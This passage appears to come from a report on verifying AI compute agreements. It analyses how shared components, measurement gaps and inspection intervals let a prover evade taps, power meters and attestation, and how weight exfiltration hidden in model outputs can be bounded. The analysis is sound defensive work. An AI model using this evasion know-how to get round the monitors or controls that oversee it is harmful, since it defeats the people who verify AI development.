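For AI verification, this favours two measures that rely on different physical evidence over two programs that read the same recording. A program that classifies power readings will have trouble detecting forbidden work that draws much the same current as permitted work. A program that examines network traffic may detect the same work easily if that work sends unusual data between chips. Two programs that read the power data will probably both have trouble, even if separate teams wrote them.

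### What to compare

For each pair of measures, the verifier compares where the code came from, which libraries it uses, which specification its authors followed and who signs its updates. The table below shows an invented example for the devices and computers behind the taps and power meters.

| | Taps | Power meters | Data gateway | Verifier's analysis computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code origin | Tap supplier, using AI model M | Meter supplier, using AI model M | Server maker, with management firmware K | Verifier's contractor, with management firmware K |
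| Signing library | E, version 3 | E, version 4 | E, version 4 | E, version 4 |
| Specification | Verifier's data format | Verifier's data format | Verifier's data format | Verifier's data format |
| Update signer | Tap supplier | Meter supplier | Server maker | Server maker |

The gateway and the analysis computer both run firmware K, but this matters less than it would if both were at the prover's site, because the prover can't easily reach the management controller in the verifier's building. AI model M is more worrying because its mistakes would be in the taps and meters. Comparing the two suppliers' source code won't settle whether they share mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault.

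All four use library E. If a flaw made the library accept false signatures, the analysis computer would accept forged data from both the taps and the meters, regardless of who made the devices. Using both versions 3 and 4 helps only if the flaw is in just one of them, and AMI's flaw affected two release series. The verifier should count the library as one shared element unless someone can show when the faulty code first appeared.

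The data format is the hardest overlap to notice because the verifier wrote it. If it has no way to mark a gap in a recording, both suppliers could follow it perfectly and the analysis computer would still read an interrupted record as continuous for both measures. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults they described came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct, but Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguity about how to compare angles. Two people could separately write the rules for what counts as a violation, one for the taps and one for the meters.

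However, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because the separation would have restricted communication between its software and system engineers, according to Littlewood and colleagues. That communication is an important protection against mistakes in the requirements. A verifier that keeps its two rule-writers apart therefore needs a third person to check both sets of rules against the agreement.

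Finally, the server maker signs updates for both the gateway and the analysis computer, so one bad release could stop both. The verifier can ask for the right to install each update on one machine some days before the other. It should also find out who maintains and tests each device, because *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) points out that a software defect does harm only when some condition triggers it. Two copies of the same faulty code may therefore fail at different times if their inputs or maintenance differ. That helps against accidents, but a prover who knows about the defect may be able to trigger it in both copies at once.

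## Check the measurement boundary

Two measures can have different keys, suppliers and software and still miss the same violation, because neither covers the place where it happens. In the invented installation, for example, the power probes and the network taps work on different physical principles, but both cover only the declared site.

To look for such gaps, the verifier can, for each boundary, name one measure that covers the far side and say how well it works. Four boundaries arise in almost any layered system: the limit of what an attestation report covers, the edge of the cluster, the time between checks, and the list of declared sites.

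### What an attestation report covers

An AI chip's attestation report covers its firmware, driver and settings, but an approved driver will run almost any program, so a chip can pass attestation and then run forbidden training for a month. Each report also describes a single moment, so a verifier who requests one a day gets no direct evidence about the hours in between. The CPU's report covers more of the software, but it too mainly describes what the virtual machine loaded at startup, unless software inside the machine records what it loads later.

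Workload certificates would move this boundary. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign a statement about each result, such as which code and data produced a model. A limited open-source version already exists. A valid certificate for one job does not rule out other jobs, so Baker and colleagues outline a design in which secure boot would make the chip certify all its work, and a prover could not delete a certificate or avoid creating one. The start-up check and the certificates would then both depend on secure boot, so a verifier should not count them as independent evidence. The verifier would also need to recognise models and data that the prover had disguised, which is still an open problem.

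Today's attestation tools cover separate components. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking them with tamper-evident cameras and logged access controls, so that outsiders could check a whole data centre. This would extend coverage from the chip to the room, but it might also concentrate trust in whatever system combines the evidence, so the verifier should be able to examine the footage and the access logs separately.

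Taps and power meters cover what lies outside this boundary, because they record what the chips do after start-up. Their own boundary is the edge of the cluster.

### The edge of the cluster

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps on the much faster links between the chips inside would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, and would probably have to sample the traffic. The edge is therefore the obvious place to start. In theory, perfect taps there would be enough, because every instruction to the cluster and every result from it has to cross it.

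This reasoning holds only if the building has no other connection. An undeclared cable, a radio link, or a person carrying out a storage drive would bypass the taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore limits its goal to results that leave "through the tapped wires".

Cankaya points out that taps on the links between racks capture all traffic between racks but miss traffic that stays within a rack. Placing several taps along the same path helps to reveal unexpected routes. Coverage is easier to check when a data centre keeps its networks physically separate, but some data centres run storage and ordinary Ethernet traffic through the same switches.

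Power metering has a similar problem at two scales. A probe on a chip's supply cable measures only that chip, so it cannot reveal a rack without probes. A meter on the building's main supply covers every rack on that supply, but it also includes cooling and misses power from other sources. Comparing the two is worthwhile because unprobed chips should widen the gap between the building's total and the sum of the probes. Neither would measure unprobed chips on an unmetered supply.

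Baker and colleagues say that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. They also say that the verifier could compare the power readings with the cooling equipment, the electrical equipment and the heat that the site gives off. Heat is a good check because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, whatever its source. But the comparison is rough, so it might reveal a hidden hall of chips but could miss a few extra racks, whose heat may fall within the normal variation of a large cooling system.

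Checking a data centre's walls matters as much as checking its cables. In what the IAEA calls design information verification, inspectors check that a nuclear facility matches the plans the state submitted. They do this after a new facility is built and repeat it until the facility closes. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for data centres, to make sure no hidden room contains undeclared chips. It would work best for buildings that inspectors can visit during construction, and less well for the many data centres that already exist.

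### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work a prover reports with the work its hardware could have done. If the hardware could have done much more, the verifier asks what the hardware was doing the rest of the time.

Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips runs for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip has a theoretical maximum of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and a well-run training job achieves about half of that. The prover declares training that took 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, which would need 1.08 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5), or 6 million chip-hours. The other 1.2 million chip-hours, a sixth of the total, need an explanation.

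The explanation may be innocent, because a prover that achieved only 42% of the maximum would have needed all 7.2 million chip-hours for the declared work. If the verifier had assumed 40% instead of 50%, it would have calculated 7.5 million chip-hours and found nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high efficiency and offering honest provers technical help to reach it.

Nuclear inspectors use a similar quantity, "material unaccounted for". The IAEA (2022) tests statistically whether measurement error could explain it, and warns that when measurements are poor, inspectors are unlikely to detect a diversion hidden within that error.

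Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting:

- **Chip-hours:** the verifier assumes that the prover ran its declared work efficiently, as in the example.
- **Operations:** the verifier estimates the total number of operations from physical measurements such as power draw.
- **Physical signatures:** the verifier counts only the chip-hours in which the pattern of power draw or traffic matches the declared work.

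Each method starts from declared work that someone has already confirmed, usually by re-running samples of it. If the verifier uses the same re-running facility to interpret the taps, a mistake at that facility could affect both the tap results and the compute accounting.

### How much a power meter can miss

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* analyzes the second method quantitatively. The energy a chip needs for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the supply voltage, all of which the prover controls. The verifier therefore has to accept a range of energy readings for the same declared work, and hidden work can fit within that range.

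The paper expresses the hidden work as a share of the operations that the chip could perform over the whole period in the declared number format. The most that the meter reading leaves possible is the smaller of two limits:

- **Energy:** h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b
- **Capacity:** (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The most and least energy a declared operation can use are r_high and r_low, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use. The term b allows for uncertainty about idle power and other overhead. The factor γ is how many times faster the chip can run in the hidden work's number format than in the declared work's.

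Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules for the three energies, and about 0.26 for b. The published speeds give γ = 2. The worst case for the verifier is when declared work uses 42% of the chip. The energy limit is then 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 = 1.16, and the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. The meter therefore cannot rule out 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the chip could do in the declared format over the entire period.

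The 1.16 figure may overstate the danger, because it combines the worst value of every quantity, and possibly no real workload reaches them all together. But the researchers ran pairs of workloads that drew the same total energy, and in one pair the second workload contained hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The worst case for these chips therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

Extra knowledge brings the upper limit down:

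| What the verifier knows or assumes, in addition to the meter reading | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it, but not the chip's clock speed | About 1 |
| Also the chip's clock speed and where it keeps its data | 0.34 |
| Also that the hidden work costs at least as much energy as two tested AI workloads | 0.071 |
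| Also that the chip was active throughout, and never cold | 0.059 |

The drop from about 1 to 0.34 depends on knowing how fast the chip's circuits were running. Nobody has a deployable way to observe that yet, though an antenna beside the rack might eventually do it. The last two rows are assumptions about the prover's behaviour, so a verifier who quotes 0.059 is relying on those assumptions as well as on a meter. The analysis also covers only one model of chip and gives no limit for a whole data centre, where a prover could choose how to spread the declared work among thousands of chips.

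Even an accurate total would not be enough to check some rules. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the number of training operations or the split between training and use, provide little information about compliance, and that a verifier needs evidence about individual workloads. A total can help check a cap on the computing power used to train one model, because no single run can use more than the total, but it is almost no help in checking a rule about what a model may learn.

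### Limiting unexplained output

Another approach is to limit what can leave the cluster, accepting that the verifier can't see everything inside it. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes routing all traffic to and from the prover's computers through a device that the verifier controls. The device records a cryptographic commitment to the encrypted traffic, so the prover can't change its account of the traffic later. From time to time the verifier picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would predict it well.

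If a permitted model would almost certainly have produced exactly this text, the text can carry very little information from a secret workload. If a thousand texts were equally likely, the choice among them could carry about ten bits.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) tests this idea against a related threat, an attacker who hides a stolen model's weights in its ordinary answers. Language models are nearly deterministic, so a verifier who knows the prompt, the model and the random seed can predict almost all of the output. The method limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the output's capacity, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

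Rinberg and colleagues put the output of inference servers at around one terabyte of tokens a day. If up to 0.5% of that remains unexplained, that is up to five gigabytes a day. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model at that rate would take at least 200 days, so the method should be a strong obstacle to the theft of a large model. But five gigabytes can hold the text of several thousand books, and a secretly trained model could stay in the building while only its answers left. The limit is much less useful if the forbidden result is a design, a plan or a piece of code.

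The proposal offers three ways to do the recomputation without revealing secrets. The prover can do it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can do it inside an enclosure that the prover controls, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the claim is true. A verifier could use two of these to avoid relying on one enclosure. All three still assume that every output goes through the verifier's device, so a cable that bypasses it would defeat all of them. The proposal is only an architecture, with a sketch of how to build a prototype.

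Random checks are efficient. If 300 randomly chosen outputs all pass, the verifier can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all outputs would fail, however large the cluster is. This holds only if the prover cannot predict which outputs the verifier will choose.

### Clocks

Taps and power meters timestamp their recordings, and the verifier uses the timestamps to match the recordings to the prover's declared schedule. If both devices use the same clock at the site, an error in that clock shifts both sets of timestamps by the same amount, so the recordings still agree with each other but may both be matched to the wrong work. The location check avoids this problem because each landmark server measures the delay with its own clock.

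The verifier can limit such errors without trusting any clock at the site. It sends the device a fresh random number to include in the next recording. The device must then have finished that recording after the verifier sent the number and before the verifier received the recording. In the invented installation, both messages would pass through the data gateway. A compromised gateway could delay them, but the verifier would notice a long delay.

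Intermittent measurements leave gaps. Baker and colleagues suggest taking them either at random times or so often that a prover could not practically slow its chips down before each one.

### The gaps between inspections

An inspection can only find evidence that still exists when the inspector arrives. The IAEA therefore bases the chance of catching an event on how often inspectors come and how long the evidence lasts. Suppose an undeclared use of chips leaves visible traces for nine days, and inspectors come once every 90 days on a random date. They then have a 10% chance of arriving in time. If they recognise the traces 80% of the time, the chance of detection is 8%. If the prover knows the date in advance, the chance of detection may be zero.

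Nuclear inspectors reduce this problem with unannounced visits and short-notice visits on random dates. At fuel fabrication plants, the operator also submits operating data to an electronic "mailbox" in nearly real time. Inspectors who then arrive at short notice can compare the plant with records the operator has already committed to. An AI agreement could likewise require a prover to file the location of its chips every day.

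Sampling lets inspectors check a large site quickly. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items at the site, D is the number of missing or fake ones, and β is the acceptable chance of detecting none of them. If 500 of 10,000 chips are missing or fake, inspectors need to check only 46 chosen at random to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. This assumes they recognise a fake chip when they examine it.

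The calculation fails if the prover can fill the gaps with 500 real chips from another site before the inspectors arrive. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and responds with simultaneous inspections of two or more facilities, carried out at the same time or within a short period, so that a state cannot have the same nuclear material counted twice. For AI chips, that period would have to be shorter than the time needed to remove, transport and reinstall the chips.

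Simultaneous inspections are especially useful when the verifier is unsure whether a signing key has been compromised. A compromised key could make one chip appear as two in the sites' lists, but counting the chips at both sites on the same day would still expose the borrowing, because a chip cannot be in two buildings at once. However, simultaneous inspections require more inspectors, and they can miss chips borrowed from a site that nobody is visiting.

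### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before 1991, IAEA inspections concentrated on declared nuclear material at declared facilities. Iraq had accepted these inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working with a United Nations commission uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme that annual inspections had left "virtually undetected", according to the Congressional Research Service (2017).

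According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted*, Iraq did some of this work at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre and concealed it from inspectors. The inspectors visited declared facilities at Tuwaitha, so the inspection boundary divided the site.

Hirsch (2004) writes that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected. Prewar estimates had suggested that Iraq would need at least four or five years to produce enough nuclear material for a bomb. Inspectors and outside analysts had different evidence, but both underestimated the programme, so national intelligence may not always catch what inspections miss.

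According to the IAEA, its experience in Iraq and North Korea showed that its checks worked well on declared material and facilities but were not well equipped to detect undeclared ones. More accurate measurements at the declared facilities would not have solved this problem.

*Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes the response, a five-year effort to reassess the system that led to agreement on a new model text in 1997. The Additional Protocol requires states to provide more information and gives inspectors access to more places, which makes it easier to investigate undeclared activities. States join voluntarily. By the end of March 2023, the protocol was in force with 141 states and Euratom, the European nuclear energy body, and another 13 states had signed it. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, has suggested that states that enrich uranium or reprocess nuclear fuel might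 need still stronger checks.

AI verification could begin with the same gap. An earlier version of the tap proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), explicitly addresses only the use of known clusters. An agreement should therefore include access to suspected sites from the start, because a government that intends to cheat can refuse access that is added later as a voluntary measure.

### Finding undeclared chips

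Chip production records look like the best place to start, because few factories make advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier check the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. New chips would be fairly easy to include, but older ones are harder. Nvidia shipped an estimated four million data centre GPUs in 2023, so losing track of just 1% would leave 40,000 chips unaccounted for, enough for a large undeclared cluster.

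Satellite images and energy data can reveal a large site without the prover's help. Brookings, a US research institute, describes data centres as "costly to conceal". A building that uses a town's worth of electricity needs power lines, cooling equipment and probably a visible construction site. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect such methods to show the broad shape of a state's investment in computing and power, but not what its computers are doing.

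These methods all depend on the size of the site. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres far apart with little loss of efficiency. Smaller sites would be harder to pick out in satellite images, electricity records and heat measurements at the same time. Baker and colleagues write that it would be hard to use images and inspections to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden.

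Whistleblowers are useful here because they can report a site of any size, and spreading the work over many sites would probably involve more people who could report it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to send relevant employees regularly to an office that the verifier controls, so that a whistleblower's visit doesn't stand out. There, an employee could compare the prover's declarations with what they know. The US financial regulator's programme paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, which shows that rewards can work. But reporting a company to one's own government is less risky than reporting one's own government to a rival, so rewards are unlikely to work as well under an AI agreement.

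Chips could also be designed to stop working unless their licences are renewed regularly. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless the verifier regularly confirms their compliance, which would make an undeclared cluster much less useful wherever it was. This would cover undeclared sites, which sensors at declared sites cannot, but it relies on the chips' own security features, as attestation does. It would also let the verifier shut down legitimate work.

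### Applying the test to the invented installation

The table below adds measures that the installation lacks and judges each one by how much of the gap it would cover.

| Boundary | What the existing measures could miss | Measure that covers the far side | How well it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up software | A forbidden program on approved firmware | Power metering and re-running of declared work | Well against ordinary hidden training; weakly against a prover who disguises it |
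| Network edge | Results that leave by another route | Inspection of cables, walls and exits | Better if inspectors also visited during construction |
| Power edge | Unprobed chips on an unmetered supply | Heat and cooling data | Roughly, and only for large additions |
| Time between inspections | Chips borrowed from another site | Simultaneous inspections | Well for the sites visited |
| List of declared sites | Training in a hidden building | Chip production records and whistleblowers | Moderately for new chips; uncertain for old ones and for small groups of staff |

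In the installation's original fault tree, the declared site was a minimal cut set by itself. With production records and a whistleblower programme added, a prover who wants to use a hidden building also has to defeat both, so the cut set grows from one element to three.

The increase is real only if the two additions are independent. If the chip factory is in the prover's country, the same government may be able to falsify the production records and frighten the staff into silence, which effectively leaves two elements instead of three. The verifier should look for production evidence outside the prover's control, which could come from factories in other countries or from the foreign suppliers of the specialised machines and materials that a domestic factory needs.

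## Estimate how much confidence is lost

A verifier that knows which elements its measures share still has to estimate how much the sharing reduces confidence. A first estimate needs only each measure's miss rate and the chance that the shared element fails.

### The joint-miss formula

Take several measures that all rely on one element. Let c be the chance that this element fails in a way that blinds them all. Let m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on be the chance that each measure misses a violation while the element works. All the measures can then miss in two ways:

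1. The shared element fails, with probability c, and every measure misses.
2. The shared element works, with probability 1 − c, and every measure misses for reasons of its own, with probability m₁ × m₂ × m₃ and so on.

Only one of these can happen at a time, so their probabilities add:

P(all miss) = c + (1 − c) × m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × …

The multiplication is valid only if the measures have no other link.

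In the invented installation, three measures can catch secret training on declared chips: attestation, the network taps and the power meters. In the worst case from the supplier check, all three depend on a signing block from company L. Suppose that each measure catches 90% of violations while the block is sound, and that there is a 5% chance that the prover can exploit a flaw in the block to defeat all three. If the measures failed independently, the probability that all three miss a violation would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Because they share the block, the probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is about 50 times as high.

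Some obvious improvements barely change this:

| System | Chance that all measures miss |
|---|---|
| Three 90% measures with nothing in common | 0.1% |
| The same three, all behind L's block | 5.1% |
| As above, with each measure improved to 99% | 5.0% |
| Three 90% measures behind the block, plus a fourth 90% measure behind it | 5.0% |
| Three 90% measures behind the block, plus an independent measure that catches only half of violations | 2.5% |
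| Three 90% measures behind the block, with the chance of a usable flaw cut to 2.5% | 2.6% |

The fourth measure might be heat sensors that sign their readings with a chip containing L's block. It reduces only the second term, which was already tiny. The independent measure might be staff interviews, with the notes taken home on paper. Interviews that catch half of violations are weak, but they still work when the block has failed, so they halve the whole figure.

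The 90% in the example is each measure's detection rate while the shared element is working, which is when measures are usually tested. Each measure's overall miss rate is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5%. If the 90% already included failures of the shared element, the joint miss rate would be 5.0% instead of 5.1%.

A shared element doubles the chance of a joint miss when c, the chance that the shared element fails, roughly equals the product of the separate miss rates. That product is 0.1% for three measures that each catch 90% of violations, and 0.001% for five. A designer who adds measures therefore has to be much surer of whatever they share, and few people could honestly claim to be even 99.9% sure of a signing block they did not make. If the verifier cannot tell whether c is 1% or 20%, the chance of a joint miss with three measures could be anywhere from 1.1% to 20.1%. Nearly all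 the uncertainty comes from c, so further investigation is most useful there.

Repeating the checks doesn't remove the problem, because a flaw in the block will still be there every week. A measure with a 20% chance of catching a violation in any one week would have an 89% chance of catching it within ten weeks if the weeks were independent.

### What agreement is worth

The same numbers determine how much a verifier should learn from several passes. Suppose it starts with a 20% suspicion that the prover is training in secret, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the chance of the observed results if there is a violation, divided by their chance if there is none. If the measures never raise false alarms, a compliant prover always passes, so the denominator is 1. The odds after a set of passes are then 0.25 times the chance that all those measures miss the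 violation.

To make the comparison fair, the independent measures here have the same overall miss rate as the dependent ones, 14.5%.

| Results so far | Chance of a violation, independent measures | Chance of a violation, measures behind L's block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One pass | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Two passes | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Three passes | 0.08% | 1.3% |
| Four passes | 0.01% | 1.2% |

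The first pass is equally strong evidence in both columns. In the last column, the second pass divides the odds of a violation by 2.4, the third by about 1.2 and the fourth by 1.02. Passing an independent measure that catches only half of violations would divide the odds by 2, so after three passes, such a measure is far more informative than another 90% measure behind the block.

If there is a violation and all three measures have missed it, Bayes' rule gives a 98% chance (0.05 ÷ 0.05095) that L's block has failed. A verifier that still suspects a violation after all three measures pass should therefore examine the block instead of repeating the measures.

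Shared elements can also make false alarms coincide. If two independent measures each raise a false alarm in 1% of weeks, both will do so in only 0.01% of weeks. If an error in a shared clock also sets off both in 0.5% of weeks, double false alarms become about 50 times as common. A verifier that treats a second alarm as confirmation could then accuse a compliant government because of a single clock error.

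### The beta-factor and alpha-factor models

The joint-miss formula applies only if someone has identified the shared element. Reliability engineers often have a record of failures without fully knowing what connected them, and they use models that work from the record.

The beta-factor model splits a component's failures into two parts. If Q is the chance that the component fails and β is the fraction of its failures that come from common causes, then βQ is the shared part and (1 − β)Q is the component's own. For three similar components:

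P(all fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

This has nearly the same form as the joint-miss formula, with βQ in place of c. In the example of L's block, Q is 0.145 and the shared part is 0.05, so β is 0.34.

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always takes out the whole group. Many real events take out two components of three, or five of eight, and the alpha-factor model allows for this. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, define each alpha factor for a group of m components as:

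αₖ = nₖ ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of failure events in which exactly k components failed. For a pair of components, α₂ is therefore the fraction of failure events in which both failed.

Alpha is a fraction of failure events and beta is a fraction of component failures, so the two differ even for the same data. If α₂ is 2%, then of every 100 failure events in pairs of components, 98 involve one component and two involve both. That makes 102 component failures, of which four were shared, so β is about 4%. Someone who copies 2% from a table of alpha factors into the beta-factor formula will underestimate the rate of shared failures by about half.

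Ma and colleagues also split the factors by cause. For electric pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 0.0107 overall, but it is 0.0152 for design faults, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for environmental causes such as heat, debris or vibration. Three of the five causes can exceed the overall figure because each cause's factor is calculated from that cause's total alone. If something similar is true of verification devices, putting them all in one room may be riskier than an average factor would suggest.

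### What the nuclear record shows

The best data on such failures come from American nuclear power plants. Ma and colleagues give these counts from the NRC's database, where a complete event is one in which every component of the group failed together:

| Period | Common-cause events | Events per year | Complete events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
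| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 (four years) | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives a typical α₂ of 0.02, so when something fails in a group of two, there is about a 1 in 50 chance that a shared cause made both fail. For a group of three, the chance that a shared cause made all three fail is about 1 in 200. Both figures are roughly half the earlier estimates based on data from 1991 to 2005.

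These averages cover very different equipment. α₂ ranges from about 0.04 to 0.15 in the ten worst categories, which include strainers, travelling screens and some kinds of valve.

The averages also depend on which years the analysts include. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, list earlier values of α₂ that range from 0.047 (1980 to 1995) down to 0.0175 (1995 to 2005). They also found that the NRC's software had been using an older set of values than the one in its reports, with α₂ at 0.041 instead of 0.026.

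Falling event counts are good news for the plants, but they leave analysts with less data. Ma and colleagues expect estimates to become "more and more difficult" and think the field may need a new method. The difficulty already shows in estimates for backup pumps driven by steam turbines. Analysts start from a general estimate for all equipment, called a prior, and adjust it with data on the particular component. Ma and Kvarfordt found that the data for these pumps wrongly included plants with only one, where two could not fail together. Only five plants had more than one. With the other plants removed, 15 years of data contained no common-cause events and at most one ordinary failure. The estimate of α₂ for failure to start rose from 0.006 to 0.02, which is the prior. It rose because the analysts had lost the evidence that had been lowering it, not because the pumps had become less reliable.

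AI verification would start in a worse position because nobody has years of failure records for these measures or a prior drawn from similar equipment.

### Whether these numbers apply to verification

One argument for borrowing the nuclear figures is that analysts otherwise usually assume, without saying so, that β is zero. Nuclear plants have trained staff, regular tests and an outside regulator, yet their backups still fail together. New verification devices from several suppliers, operating in a building the prover runs, are unlikely to do better. A β of 4% is therefore a plausible minimum for accidental failures, such as a bad software update or an expired certificate.

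The choice of model affects the result less than the decision to include some dependence. Suppose three measures each miss 10% of violations overall:

| Assumption | Chance that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% |
| Alpha factors from nuclear plants | 0.3% |
| Beta factor of 4% | 0.5% |
| A 5% chance that a shared element has failed | 5.0% |

The alpha-factor row uses Ma and Kvarfordt's values for groups of three, in which 98.1% of failure events involve one component, 1.44% involve two and 0.47% involve all three. Per 1,000 events, that is about 1,024 component failures, of which 14 belong to triple events. If each measure misses 10% of the time, all three therefore miss in a shared event about 0.14% of the time. Three separate misses add 0.09%, and a shared miss by two measures plus a separate miss by the third adds 0.04%.

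The case against borrowing the nuclear factors is stronger for deliberate cheating, because those factors come from equipment failures that nobody timed. In the 2021 report, analysts had classed only three of the 268 common-cause events from 1997 to 2015 as lethal shocks, meaning events that are certain to disable every component exposed to them. A stolen signing key has that effect on every measure that trusts it. The nuclear factors also shrink as groups grow. The chance that a failure event disables the whole group is 2% for two components, 0.25% for four and 0.02% for eight. But the theft of a key that eight measures trust would defeat all eight as surely as it would defeat two.

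Ma and colleagues report a concern that factors from backups within one nuclear reactor would overstate the risk for equipment in two reactors on the same site, because the links between them are probably weaker. The NRC usually groups components that are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. A network tap and a power meter are similar in few of those respects, so a factor for identical pumps might be too high for their accidental failures and far too low for an attack on a part they share.

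One failure in a digital control system can disable several kinds of equipment, and Ma and colleagues recommend modelling this dependency explicitly, as NRC analysts already do when a pump needs electricity. A verifier can do the same by giving each known shared key, gateway or supplier its own c. It can then add a beta factor for undiscovered dependencies and try several values, since there is no data to choose between 4% and 15%. That factor would also have to account for separately written programs tending to fail on the same inputs.

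### The average case and the worst case

A figure such as 5.1% is an average over the provers the verifier might face, most of which have no way through L's block. It applies to a prover that decides to cheat without knowing whether it has a way through.

A careful prover would check that an attack works before cheating. Cankaya warns that a prover could secretly test attacks on replicas of the verification equipment and use only those that proved reliable. Suppose that five provers in 100 have a way through the block, and that a prover cheats only if it has one. Those five cheat undetected and the other 95 comply. The system would catch 94.9% of reckless cheaters, but it catches none of the provers that actually cheat. A pass is also no evidence that a careful prover is complying, because it would pass whether or not it was cheating.

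To find the worst case, the verifier can assume that the prover has already defeated an element and calculate what is left. This needs no estimate of c. For secret training on declared chips, with each measure again missing 10%:

| Element already defeated | Measures still working | Chance that all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Attestation, taps, power meters | 0.1% |
| Vendor key | Taps, power meters | 1% |
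| Data gateway | Attestation | 10% |
| L's block | None | 100% |

Every system reaches 100% if the prover defeats enough of it, so a verifier that looked only at the worst case would reject them all. The verifier should also consider how much the prover has to defeat and how hard that is. A cheater will choose the easiest minimal cut set, so the verifier should estimate the money, time and accomplices each one requires and judge the system by the easiest. A cut set with fewer elements is not always easier to defeat. For example, corrupting the gateway and stealing a vendor key might be easier than finding a usable flaw in L's block.

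Having several routes also raises the prover's average chance of success. Suppose the prover has a 20% chance of being able to corrupt the gateway without detection and a 10% chance of getting the vendor key. If those are independent, it has a 2% chance of doing both. With the 5% chance for the block, the chance that it has at least one complete route is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. This assumes that success on one element doesn't help with another. For a state intelligence service with skilled staff it probably does, so the verifier should put this figure next to the worst-case table and not rely on it alone.

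### Covert cheaters

The figures so far measure the chance of catching a cheater. An agreement also depends on whether that chance is high enough to discourage cheating. Cryptographers have modeled this in work on how parties that distrust each other can compute a joint result without revealing their private data.

Older security models assumed either that a dishonest party would follow the rules while trying to learn more than it should, or that it might do anything. Protocols for the first kind are efficient but weak, and protocols for the second were very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, defined an intermediate kind, a party that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many companies and governments.

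Covert-security protocols have a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a party attempts to cheat, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε, so some cheating may still succeed. In the basic construction, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens one at random to check that it is correct. A party that has tampered with one copy has an even chance of exposure, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε is 9/10. Under the weakest version of the definition, the two-copy protocol takes about twice the work of one that offers no protection against active cheating.

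Cankaya applies this to AI verification. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure is greater than the expected gain. A cheater also has to escape detection every time, so its risk of being caught grows with each violation. If each violation has a 20% chance of detection, a prover that commits ten has about an 11% chance of escaping, and one that commits 30 has about a 0.1% chance. The verifier can therefore rely on random samples and add imperfect measures until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

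A shared element removes deterrence for a prover that knows it can defeat that element. Suppose that the prover would lose 100 units if exposed and gain 60 if it cheated successfully. If it doesn't know whether it can defeat L's block, its expected loss from exposure is 99.9 with independent measures and 94.9 with all three behind the block, so it should comply either way. If it knows it can defeat the block, its expected loss is zero, however large the penalty. Aumann and Lindell require ε to hold for every possible cheater, so by their standard the flaw reduces ε from 0.999 to zero.

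Cankaya argues that replicas don't make cheating easy, because each attack would still have to get past every layer at once. This is a good reason to use layers, but only where they are separate. If they share an element, the prover can practice against that one component, and an attack that beats it also works against every measure and in every later violation.

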